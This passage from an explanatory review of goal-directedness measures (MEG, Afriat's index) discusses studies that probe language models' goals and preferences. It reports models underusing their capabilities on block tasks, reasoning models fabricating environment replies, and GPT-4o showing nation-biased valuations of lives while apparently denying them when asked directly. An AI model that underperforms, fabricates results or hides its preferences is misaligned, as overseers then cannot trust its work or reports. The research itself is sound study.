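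which is highest, among the meals the mouse could afford on each day, at the meal it actually took. Many other utility functions would do equally well.

### How far from consistent?

Real buyers nearly always make a few inconsistent choices, so a pass-or-fail test is too strict. *Afriat's efficiency index* measures how severe the inconsistencies are. The observer counts a purchase as a rejection of another bundle only if that bundle cost at most a fraction *e* of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the inconsistencies disappear.

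For the inconsistent mouse, each rejected meal required 8 of the 10 available presses. If *e* is above 0.8, both rejections still count as strict and contradict each other. At *e* = 0.8, each rejected meal only just fits within the reduced budget. The mouse could then be indifferent between the two meals, which removes the contradiction, so its index is 0.8. Economists usually interpret this to mean that a mouse with a consistent goal could be wasting up to 20% of its budget through poor choices.

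An index of 0.8 is low compared with what random choice usually produces, so it should not be read as "80% goal-directed". Suppose a random buyer picks any point on each day's budget line with equal probability. Monday's meal is strictly affordable at Tuesday's prices only if it contains fewer than 3⅓ crumbs, which happens one time in three. Tuesday's meal is strictly affordable at Monday's prices only if it contains fewer than 3⅓ seeds, which also happens one time in three. A contradiction requires both, so it arises one time in nine. Random buyers therefore pass the test 89% of the time, and 96% of them score higher than the mouse with the index of 0.8.

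The probability that a random buyer fails is the test's *power*. Stephen Bronars proposed calculating it in this way in 1987, and it does for purchases what random guessing does in MEG. Without it, a pass means little. If prices never change and only the budget varies, no choices can contradict each other and the power is zero. The power grows as the observer collects more purchases at prices that make the budget lines cross:

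| Purchases at each of the two price levels | Probability that a random buyer fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 97% |

Economists sometimes subtract the random buyers' pass rate from the pass rate of the people they studied. If everyone in a group passes, the group scores 1 − 0.89 = 0.11 on the two-purchase test and 0.97 on the twenty-purchase test.

To run the test, the observer compares every pair of purchases and then looks for longer chains. The number of steps is proportional to the cube of the number of purchases, so a thousand purchases need about a billion simple steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. She can find the index by bisection, just as she can find the best β for MEG. Some alternatives are much harder to compute. For example, finding the largest fully consistent subset of purchases is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in all cases.

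Like MEG, even a powerful test can't distinguish a desire from a mechanical rule. A program that always spends half the budget on cheese and half on seeds will never make inconsistent choices, because its purchases are exactly those of a buyer who wants to maximise the product of the two quantities.

### Why mazes are harder than shops

The same reasoning applies to the two-square world. Staying on A and moving from B to A both amount to choosing A over B, so a mouse that does both is consistent. A mouse that always stays contradicts itself, because it chooses A over B when it is on A and B over A when it is on B. A mouse that always moves also contradicts itself, since it makes the opposite choice on each square. If the observer rules out indifference, the two policies that score 2 under random square rewards are the only ones that pass the test.

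Longer sequences can't be translated so simply. Suppose the mouse walks away from a crumb into an empty corridor because the corridor leads to a whole cheese, then leaves the corridor for the crumb on the way back. A test that treats every step as a purchase would count these steps as a contradiction, because the mouse appears to prefer the corridor to the crumb and also the crumb to the corridor. Yet both steps belong to one sensible plan.

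The observer can instead treat the whole policy as a single choice of bundle. The bundle is the average number of steps the mouse spends on each square, and the alternatives are the bundles that all the other policies would produce. But this gives her only one choice per maze, so to find contradictions she has to watch the same mouse in several mazes, and its tastes must not change between them. Changes in taste caused by hunger, learning or boredom can look like inconsistency. For example, a mouse that has just eaten ten crumbs may take seeds instead without contradicting its earlier choices.

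The observer also can't assume that more is better. In a shop, a buyer who chooses a more expensive bundle could have bought the cheaper one and spent the difference on something else, so she must strictly prefer her choice. In a maze, an extra step on one square means one step fewer on another, so nothing corresponds to the money left over. Any behaviour is then consistent with a mouse that is indifferent between all squares. The observer has to rule out indifference explicitly, for example by requiring that some square be worth more than another. Even then, a single weak preference may be enough for a mostly aimless policy to pass the test.

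Finally, a price list shows exactly what a buyer could have had. To work out what the mouse in a maze could have done instead, the observer needs the environment dynamics, as she does for MEG.

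## What have these methods shown about language models?

A MEG score over the text a language model writes is uninformative. Suppose a model with its randomness switched off writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. An observer who allows any utility function over texts can give this text a value of 1 and every other text 0. The model then gets the maximum score of 100 × log 50,000, or about 1,082, whether it wrote a business plan or the word "the" a hundred times. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score when it is scored against its own actions.

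Turning on random sampling doesn't help, because a utility function made from the model's own log-probabilities still reproduces its behaviour exactly. The score is then 1,082 minus the entropy of the text, so it measures only how predictable the model is.

The studies below score things such as the towers a model builds, the routes it takes through a maze and the outcomes it says it prefers, and none of them calculates MEG. They differ in where the goal comes from. Everitt and colleagues state a goal in the prompt and measure how well the model pursues it, as do Arghal and colleagues. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, infer a utility function from the model's choices. Xu and Rivera neither state a goal nor infer one.

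### Reading sparse training from a model's activations

Xu and Rivera's score is a ratio of a policy's probabilities under two sampling schemes. For language models, they replaced the sampling schemes with two ways of training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a collection of maths problems. Some versions learned from their errors on every token (a *dense* loss), and others on only one token or ten (a *sparse* loss). They then trained a classifier to tell the versions apart by their *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

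Xu and Rivera tested the classifier on versions they had fine-tuned on different problems, from the Orca Math dataset. It rated the one-token versions as most likely to be sparse, then the ten-token versions, then the dense ones, although its training data included no ten-token versions. A second classifier, trained only on ten-token and dense versions, correctly rated the one-token versions as the sparsest.

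The classifiers evidently detect something about training that carries over from one dataset to another, but it is doubtful that this is goal-directedness. Sparse rewards favour far-sighted policies in a maze because the mouse's early moves determine whether it ever reaches the cheese. In ordinary fine-tuning, the dataset supplies all the tokens before the one being scored, so no earlier choice by the model can affect its loss. Training therefore does not reward the model for choosing tokens for their later effects.

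As in the taxi-driving game, the classifier may also be detecting unfinished training, since a loss on one token carries much less information than a loss on a whole solution. Researchers could check this by stopping the dense training once it has changed the weights as much as the sparse training did. The choice of tokens may matter too. Xu and Rivera describe them as a random subset, but their code takes the last ones, which in a maths solution usually contain the answer.

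They speculate that pre-training on text is such a dense signal that it could produce a model that follows instructions without being goal-directed. Their experiment would support this if the sparsely trained versions also behaved in a more goal-directed way, but that needs a separate test of behaviour. This is an early result from 2024, on a model that Meta has since replaced.

### Able but not trying

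Everitt and colleagues provide such a behavioural test. They score a model by dividing its improvement over random action by the improvement it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. They estimate those capabilities by breaking a task into steps and testing the model on each step alone.

The tasks involve three, four or five toy blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It doesn't know the blocks' heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% each time. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the experimenters record its errors. They then run 10,000 simulations in which they add errors from this record to the true heights and pick the two blocks that look tallest. The average height of the resulting towers is what the model could achieve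 if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task.

With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring skill would allow 17.3 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17.3 − 15) = 0.65. (These figures are an illustration, not results.)

| Task | What the model has to do | What the experimenters test separately |
|---|---|---|
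| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating heights, picking the best arrangement |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers move by move | The same three skills, and building given towers |
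| Combined | Do the same, starting with unknown heights | All of the above |

In the plan-and-execute task, the environment replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to 20% of its replies.

The experimenters tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask for each number of blocks. Most did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They also seemed to fall somewhat short in the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure.

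The clearest symptom was that every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, and then built its towers without doing so. The towers were suboptimal as a result.

The goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built about as well as they did when building was the only task. The GPT-4 models scored lower because they built almost perfectly in isolation but no better than the others in the full task.

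A long conversation can itself make a model perform worse. To check for this, the experimenters led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the undivided task, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did far worse than its measuring skill allowed.

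The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two other tests gave a similar order, with a few exceptions. One tested whether a model would rebuild a collapsed tower, and the other counted how many measurements it took when all it had to do was measure. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They caution that the measurement count can mislead, because a language model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same action, which looks like persistence.

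The method cannot detect consistent laziness. A model that never takes more than one measurement will make large errors in the subtask, so its estimated capability will be as low as its actual performance and it will score 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks. The drop in measurements suggests that this assumption holds for the models they tested.

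The experiment measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that the model lacks goals. Developers may train models to keep outputs short and finish promptly, and a model that measures each block once may be pursuing those goals efficiently.

Newer models have replaced all eight, so the rankings are weak evidence about current systems. The experimenters also tried models that reason at length before acting, but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies.

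### Following a model through a maze

In February 2026, Arghal and colleagues published a study of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave the model a prompt containing a map of a square grid and asked it to reach the goal square, one move at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to mazes with a single route between any two squares.

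The model made optimal moves 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. On open grids all its moves were optimal, compared with 67% in the full mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so its success doesn't seem to depend on accidental features of particular layouts.

The model was more easily distracted by objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Its success rate was 71%, compared with 76% in a matched maze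 without a key, but with about a hundred pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer looking for unknown goals could instead add the key to the target variables. If the model takes the route with the key 67% of the time, predictions based on this preference beat a coin flip by about 0.06 nats per run, compared with 0.69 for a perfectly reliable preference. This is weak evidence of a second goal.

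A wrong move may mean that the model isn't trying to reach the goal, or that it has misread the map. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. Each probe took the activations and a square's coordinates and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. It tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, but its best guess for each was on average less than two squares from the true position.

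The predictions for all the squares form a decoded map, a rough picture of what the model represents about the grid. The experimenters then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on this map:

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
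| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across grid sizes, 58% of the model's wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

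This is plausible, but if the decoded maps captured the model's beliefs well, they should predict its moves better than the true grid does. In most rows of the results they do worse, averaging 82.5% across grid sizes, compared with 86.9% for the true grids. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using only the most likely position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the true grid. However, if a move counts as optimal whenever it suits any candidate, adding candidates will raise the figure even when the candidates are wrong.

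Some of the matches are also due to chance. In a maze with a single route, one move in four is optimal, so random moves would sometimes match the decoded map. As with MEG, the observer should subtract the match rate expected from random moves before treating the matches as evidence of a goal.

Probes also found traces of plans. A probe could predict the model's first action 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about its move and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best result for predicting all of the first five actions was 7.3%, before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Five correct predictions don't necessarily mean that the model had planned five steps, though. If the model has to go a long way to the right, a probe that has picked up only the direction of the goal can predict "right" five times.

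The experimenters also tried mazes in which the model could see only the squares near it. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps unnecessarily, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, didn't walk into walls but made the other two mistakes. The experimenters couldn't tell whether these mistakes showed a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness, so they kept to fully visible grids.

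### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Instead of giving a model a goal, Mazeika and colleagues asked what it preferred. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and calculated how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* utility model, which gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

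$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *z* is the gap between the two means in standard deviations, and Φ converts it into a probability. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0, and each σ is 0.5, the model should choose the better one 92% of the time.

This restricts behaviour, unlike a utility function over all possible texts, because only 1,000 fitted numbers must account for choices between 124,750 pairs of outcomes. Most patterns of choice would fit badly. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose at random.

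Mazeika and colleagues cite earlier revealed-preference experiments in which language models behaved rationally in small tasks such as dividing a budget. Economists apply Afriat's index to data from this kind of task. Mazeika and colleagues consider the tasks too narrow to show that a model has a general system of values.

Consistent choices don't by themselves show that a model pursues anything. A program that ranked the descriptions by how pleasant they sound would never produce a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran further tests, including one of whether models value means according to the ends they lead to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two final outcomes. If one start has a 70% chance of the good outcome and the other 20%, and the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starts should be worth 0.7 and 0.2, a calculation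 MacDermott and colleagues also use to construct a stand-in for a distant goal. Larger models came closer to the expected values, and the effect disappeared when the experimenters substituted unrealistic probabilities. Ranking descriptions by how pleasant they sound wouldn't obviously produce this result.

In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a museum. The largest gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities also predict answers when models aren't choosing between "A" and "B", but the test didn't measure whether models would act on their answers.

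The results depend on how experimenters handle differences in wording and option order. If a model always answers "A", swapping the options makes it choose each outcome half the time, and the method records indifference. A bias towards one position is therefore recorded as a weak preference instead of a contradiction. Human choices also change with framing, so averaging over framings is reasonable, but the average may not describe how the model acts in any single situation.

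The best-known finding shows that a model's apparent preferences can depend on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's if asked outright. They treat the choices as evidence of its underlying values and the denial as superficial. But asking directly is also a way to elicit a preference, so an observer needs a reason to trust one method over the other when they disagree.

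The calculation can also make a moderate preference look extreme. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of *N* lives as *a* log *N* + *b*, with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.2 for both countries, so that saving ten times as many lives adds only 0.46 to utility. A difference of 0.46 between the two values of *b* then produces a ten-to-one exchange rate. If σ is 0.5 for each outcome, the model chooses the favoured country only 74% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. An extreme exchange rate may therefore partly reflect a model's insensitivity to the number of lives.

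GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and its successors may not share its particular preferences. Across the 23 models tested in early 2025, larger models tended to have more coherent preferences. If the trend holds, newer models should be more coherent still, which researchers can check by repeating the experiment.

### What access to the internals can settle

The observer needed a record of what each mouse had smelled to tell the one with the poor nose from the one with little interest in cheese. A neural network's activations might provide a similar record, and the decoded maps are a first attempt to read it.

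MacDermott and colleagues see two other possible advantages in reverse-engineering the algorithm that a network has learned, if it could be done. Researchers might discover which variables the network is trying to influence, including ones they would never have thought to measure, and what it would pursue in circumstances it has not yet met. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues considered behavioural methods more tractable because the study of neural networks' internal mechanisms was still at an early stage.

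They hope to combine the approaches by calculating MEG for utility functions that take a network's hidden states as inputs. In the maze experiment, the observer would no longer have to decide whether to include the key among her targets. If the network represents the key, the class of utility functions could include a preference for it. She would still need to know how each possible move would change later hidden states, which she can find out by running the network in a simulated maze.

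However, hidden states also contain information about the network's next action. In the maze experiment, a probe correctly predicted the next move two-thirds of the time after the model had reasoned. A utility function over those activations could reward states in which the network is about to do what it then does, which brings back the made-to-measure goal. To avoid this, the observer would have to use only activations that represent the world. These may be hard to separate from activations that encode the next action, since the probe beat random guessing even before the model had reasoned.

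Overfitting is another danger. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 activations per token at a single layer, so even a linear utility function over them has 2,880 weights. By the earlier approximation, fitting those weights to 3,000 independent runs could inflate the score by about 0.5.

Finally, a probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether a representation guides behaviour, the observer has to change it and see whether the moves change as predicted. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt by replacing activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the action. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the kind of tokens where the probes had read the map, had no effect.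 They therefore leave open whether the decoded maps guide the model's moves.

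## Do the scores measure the system or the observer's model of it?

The mouse that always turns left scores 0 when the target is cheese and the maximum when the target is its final square. Both scores are correct for the same mouse. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits an observer's model, rather than a property of the system alone. The observer's choices do affect the score, but some distort it much more than others.

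### Choosing what to measure

MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the targets are too close to the system's actions, almost any predictable system looks goal-directed. On a dry floor the mouse's final square reveals its move, so scoring the final square amounts to scoring the move. If the observer leaves out the variables that the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. A recommender that tries to make its users easier to predict could seem to have no goal if the observer measures only the users' political opinions.

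The score also depends on how finely the observer divides up the options. Suppose there is cheese behind one of four doors, and a mouse opens the right one on half of the trials, twice as often as chance. The observer could record which door it opens, or only whether it opens the right one:

| Mouse | Score if she records which door | Score if she records only right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the right door on 50% of trials | 0.14 | 0 |
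| Opens a door at random | 0 | 0.13 |

With only two recorded options, random guessing is right half the time, so the first mouse looks random and the second, which is right on only 25% of trials, seems to avoid cheese. The second column describes both mice poorly because they were choosing between four doors.

MacDermott and colleagues reply that MEG measures how much evidence a set of variables provides that a system is goal-directed, and that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. This is a good answer when the score is low. An observer who has measured the mouse's goal-directedness only with respect to cheese has learned nothing about whether it cares about lamps, and she can add lamps to her target variables without lowering the score.

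The reply is less convincing for high scores. If the mouse always turns left, that is strong evidence that it isn't flipping a coin, but hardly any evidence that it wants to be on the left-hand square, since a simple habit would produce the same behaviour. A high score is better evidence of a goal when the target is further from the action, as when a mouse reaches the cheese by different moves in different mazes.

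### Missing cheese, a black hole and a rival mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* uses a series of thought experiments to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In the first, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random can't be distinguished from one looking for cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

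MEG gives a score of zero here because the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but object that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The behaviours are equal only in that none of them is goal-directed by MEG's measure, which compares a mouse with random guessing, not with the best score available in its maze.

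The question is harder to answer when the mouse is mistaken about its world. Suppose a mouse has learned that boxes smelling of cheese contain cheese, and someone empties the boxes but leaves the smell. The mouse still goes straight to the box that smells. Its score for cheese is 0 in the world as it is, but 0.69 in the world it learned about. The second score seems to describe the mouse better. To calculate it, the observer has to replace the real consequences of the mouse's moves with the ones the mouse expects, and she can't see those expectations.

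Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move and so has only one option. Its maximum score is therefore log 1 = 0, and they grant that the no-influence result may already cover this case. They then put the mouse back and replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes. The score is again zero, because every policy has the same expected utility. The proof of the no-influence result needs only this condition, though the result as stated may not apply, since the observer's diagram could still contain an arrow from the move to the black hole. If the observer's target is instead the side from which the mouse falls in, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69, so the example raises the same problem of choosing variables.

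Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is more serious. They point out that one can always add another condition to a goal, and that it is hard to say in general which version a system is pursuing. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we can also ask whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it.

More varied trials can settle some of these questions. If the only cheese the mouse meets is mozzarella, "it wants cheese" and "it wants mozzarella" both score 0.69. If the cheese is cheddar on half of the trials and the mouse goes to it just as reliably, the first goal still scores 0.69 but the second scores 0.35, because it predicts nothing on the cheddar trials. Some distinctions will always remain untested, so an observer can't determine the mouse's exact goal from its behaviour. This has little effect on the unknown-utility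 score, which is the same whichever of two equally predictive goals the observer names.

In the last example, two mice smell the same cheese and each responds to what the other does. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this puts a loop in the causal diagram, so the usual calculations no longer work. The observer can often avoid the loop by using a separate variable for each moment, so that each mouse reacts to the other's previous move. The second mouse's habits then become part of the first mouse's environment, and the observer can score the first mouse as before.

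This solution fails when each mouse chooses its strategy with the other's in mind. Suppose there are two crumbs on the left and one on the right, and the second mouse is a bully that wants only to stop the first from eating. Each mouse picks a side, and the first eats what is on its side unless the bully picks the same one. At the game's *Nash equilibrium*, where neither mouse can do better by changing its strategy alone, the first mouse goes left one time in three and the bully two times in three. Against the bully's strategy, every policy gives the first mouse the same expected utility, two-thirds of a crumb, so it scores zero even though it is playing perfectly.

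A game-theoretic version of the score could predict the first mouse's moves from the equilibrium, which beats coin flipping by 0.06. But Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Some games have several equilibria, so the observer would also have to choose between them. Of their examples, this one is the most serious problem for MEG, especially for systems that negotiate or compete.

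Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be detected inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly. But networks trained on different tasks would presumably behave differently, so an observer might have told them apart by running them.

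Their conclusion is milder than their title suggests. They don't claim the measures are fundamentally misguided, and they are open to using them as practical tools if researchers make the underlying assumptions clear and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

### Frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from goals to agency in general. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that an observer needs a prior commitment to decide whether a system meets each of these four conditions, and call the commitments together a *reference frame*.

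The effect of the boundary between agent and environment is the easiest to see. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The mouse whose nose is right on 80% of trials raises the same question. If the nose counts as part of the environment, the mouse always follows the signal it receives and scores 0.69. If the nose counts as part of the mouse, the mouse goes to the cheese only 80% of the time and scores 0.19.

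Abel and colleagues base their argument about the source of action on *Discovering Agents*, which accepts that whether one finds an agent in a causal model depends on which variables the model includes. They point out that goals can be attributed even to a broken thermostat, since one that always sets the room to 20° can be said to want 20°. A fixed rule from inputs to actions counts as adaptive if adaptation requires only a change in output, but not if it requires the system to change the rule itself.

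Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to future work. It shows that an observer has to choose a frame, but not that all frames are equally good. A car's speed is 100 km/h relative to the road and zero relative to its driver, yet speed isn't a matter of opinion, because everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Likewise, two observers who agree on the variables, the dynamics and the class of goals will calculate the same MEG score for a policy. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can convert speeds between frames, while there is no general way to convert a score for cheese into a score for lamps.

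Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing one. If so, an observer can justify her frame by showing that it helps her predict what the system does next.

### A world in which any behaviour makes sense

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* and its mathematical companion, by McGregor and colleagues, consider an observer who makes hardly any of these choices in advance. The observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, and may attribute to the system any goal together with any beliefs about its surroundings.

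They represent the system's behaviour as a *transducer*, which gives the probability of each possible output. After producing an output and receiving an input, it turns into a new transducer that describes the behaviour from then on. The attributed beliefs and goal form a second transducer, the *teleo-environment*, which takes actions as input and returns sensor readings. It also sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't see. The theorist may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no other policy has a higher probability than the system's own behaviour of producing success at least once. The system then behaves as a perfectly rational agent would if it believed it lived in that world and wanted success.

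Every system passes this test, because McGregor and colleagues define a "doom" environment in which no system can succeed, so every policy is optimal. A natural response is to require a teleo-environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. They prove that such an environment exists for every deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, and for no others.

One half of the proof concerns random policies. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its probability of success is the average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, every policy in it must be optimal too, so the mixture isn't the only optimal policy.

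For the other half, they construct a world around the behaviour. For the mouse that always turns left, this is a world where each left turn brings success with probability ½ until the mouse first turns right, after which success is impossible. A mouse that turns left forever is certain to succeed eventually. One that first turns right on its fourth move has only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 7/8. The same construction works for any deterministic behaviour, however pointless it looks.

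Requiring the system's beliefs to change sensibly as it learns doesn't rule out contrived attributions, because a contrived attribution that fits at the start will always meet this requirement later. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment now, its continuation is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment later. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the extra assumption that the system hasn't succeeded yet, because nothing it does after succeeding matters.

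McGregor and colleagues conclude that their work calls into question whether anyone can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents by asking if a system's behaviour is optimal for some task. They single out Orseau and colleagues' method, which assumes that the observer already has well-defined classes of agents and devices.

The theorem does not undermine a score that restricts the possible goals and beliefs. No utility function over squares makes endless pacing between two squares the only optimal policy. With unrestricted beliefs, the pacing is easy to explain, because the mouse might believe that if it paused even once, it would never get cheese. MEG excludes this explanation by using the real dynamics. That restriction made the score misleading for the mouse with the empty boxes, but dropping it would make every deterministic system look perfectly goal-directed. An observer who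 wants to allow for mistaken beliefs still has to limit them, for example to worlds that the mouse has experienced.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* notes that its framework identifies only which attributions are consistent, not which are better. It says that explaining a system's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must do exactly what it does will rarely be fruitful, and suggests that limits on what the system can compute or remember may provide a better way to choose between attributions.

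Such limits change the theorem. Suppose a mouse passes two identical junctions and gets cheese only by going straight on at the first and turning at the second. It can't remember whether it has already passed a junction. Always turning and never turning both fail. If it turns with probability *p* at each junction, it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½, so the only optimal policy for a mouse with no memory is to flip a fair coin at each junction. This is a version of the absent-minded driver, a decision theory problem that McGregor and colleagues use to make the point. The mouse scores zero on MEG because its behaviour is exactly what we would predict if it were choosing at random.

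### Separating the goal from the errors

The observer also has to assume something about how the system makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. So without assumptions about the planner, even an observer with complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

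Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner could be just as strange there. A preference for short descriptions may not help either, since the contrived pairs are about as short as any pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic pair is probably longer because it has to contain more information about the person, though they can't prove it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people's preferences would have to say how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also concede that the ranking by length depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions, and that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one.

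This is a severe problem for a helper trying to act on the inferred goal. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which the policy's shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall. Without assumptions about the planner, the helper can't rule out that this reward function is the real one.

Not knowing the true goal is less of a problem for a goal-directedness score, because the score depends only on how well a goal predicts behaviour. For example, "the mouse likes cheese and is fairly good at getting it" and "the mouse hates cheese and is fairly bad at avoiding it" give the same predictions, with β = log 2 for the first and β = −log 2 for the second, so both give a score of 0.19.

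But the assumed pattern of errors still affects the score. Suppose there are ten crumbs behind one door, nine behind another and none behind a third. A mouse that can see all this opens the first door on 80% of trials and each of the others on 10%. If the observer assumes that the mouse wants as many crumbs as possible, she gets different scores from different error models:

| Assumed goal | Assumed errors | Gain over guessing |
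|---|---|---|
| As many crumbs as possible | All wrong doors equally likely | 0.46 |
| As many crumbs as possible | Worse mistakes less likely, as in MEG | 0.21 |
| Any function of the number of crumbs | Worse mistakes less likely, as in MEG | 0.46 |

In the second row, the model predicts that the mouse will choose nine crumbs far more often than none, because nine is nearly as good as ten. In the last row, the search recovers the lost accuracy by assigning nine crumbs no more value than none. A wrong error model can therefore lower the score when the goal is known, but when the goal is unknown it may distort the inferred goal and leave the score unchanged.

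People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity. Soft-optimality plays a similar role in MEG. An observer can test how well soft-optimality predicts a particular system's behaviour, but good predictions don't prove that the system's departures from the best action are errors.

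### Changing the world and watching the system

*Discovering Agents* instead counts a system as an agent only if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it doesn't count as an agent.

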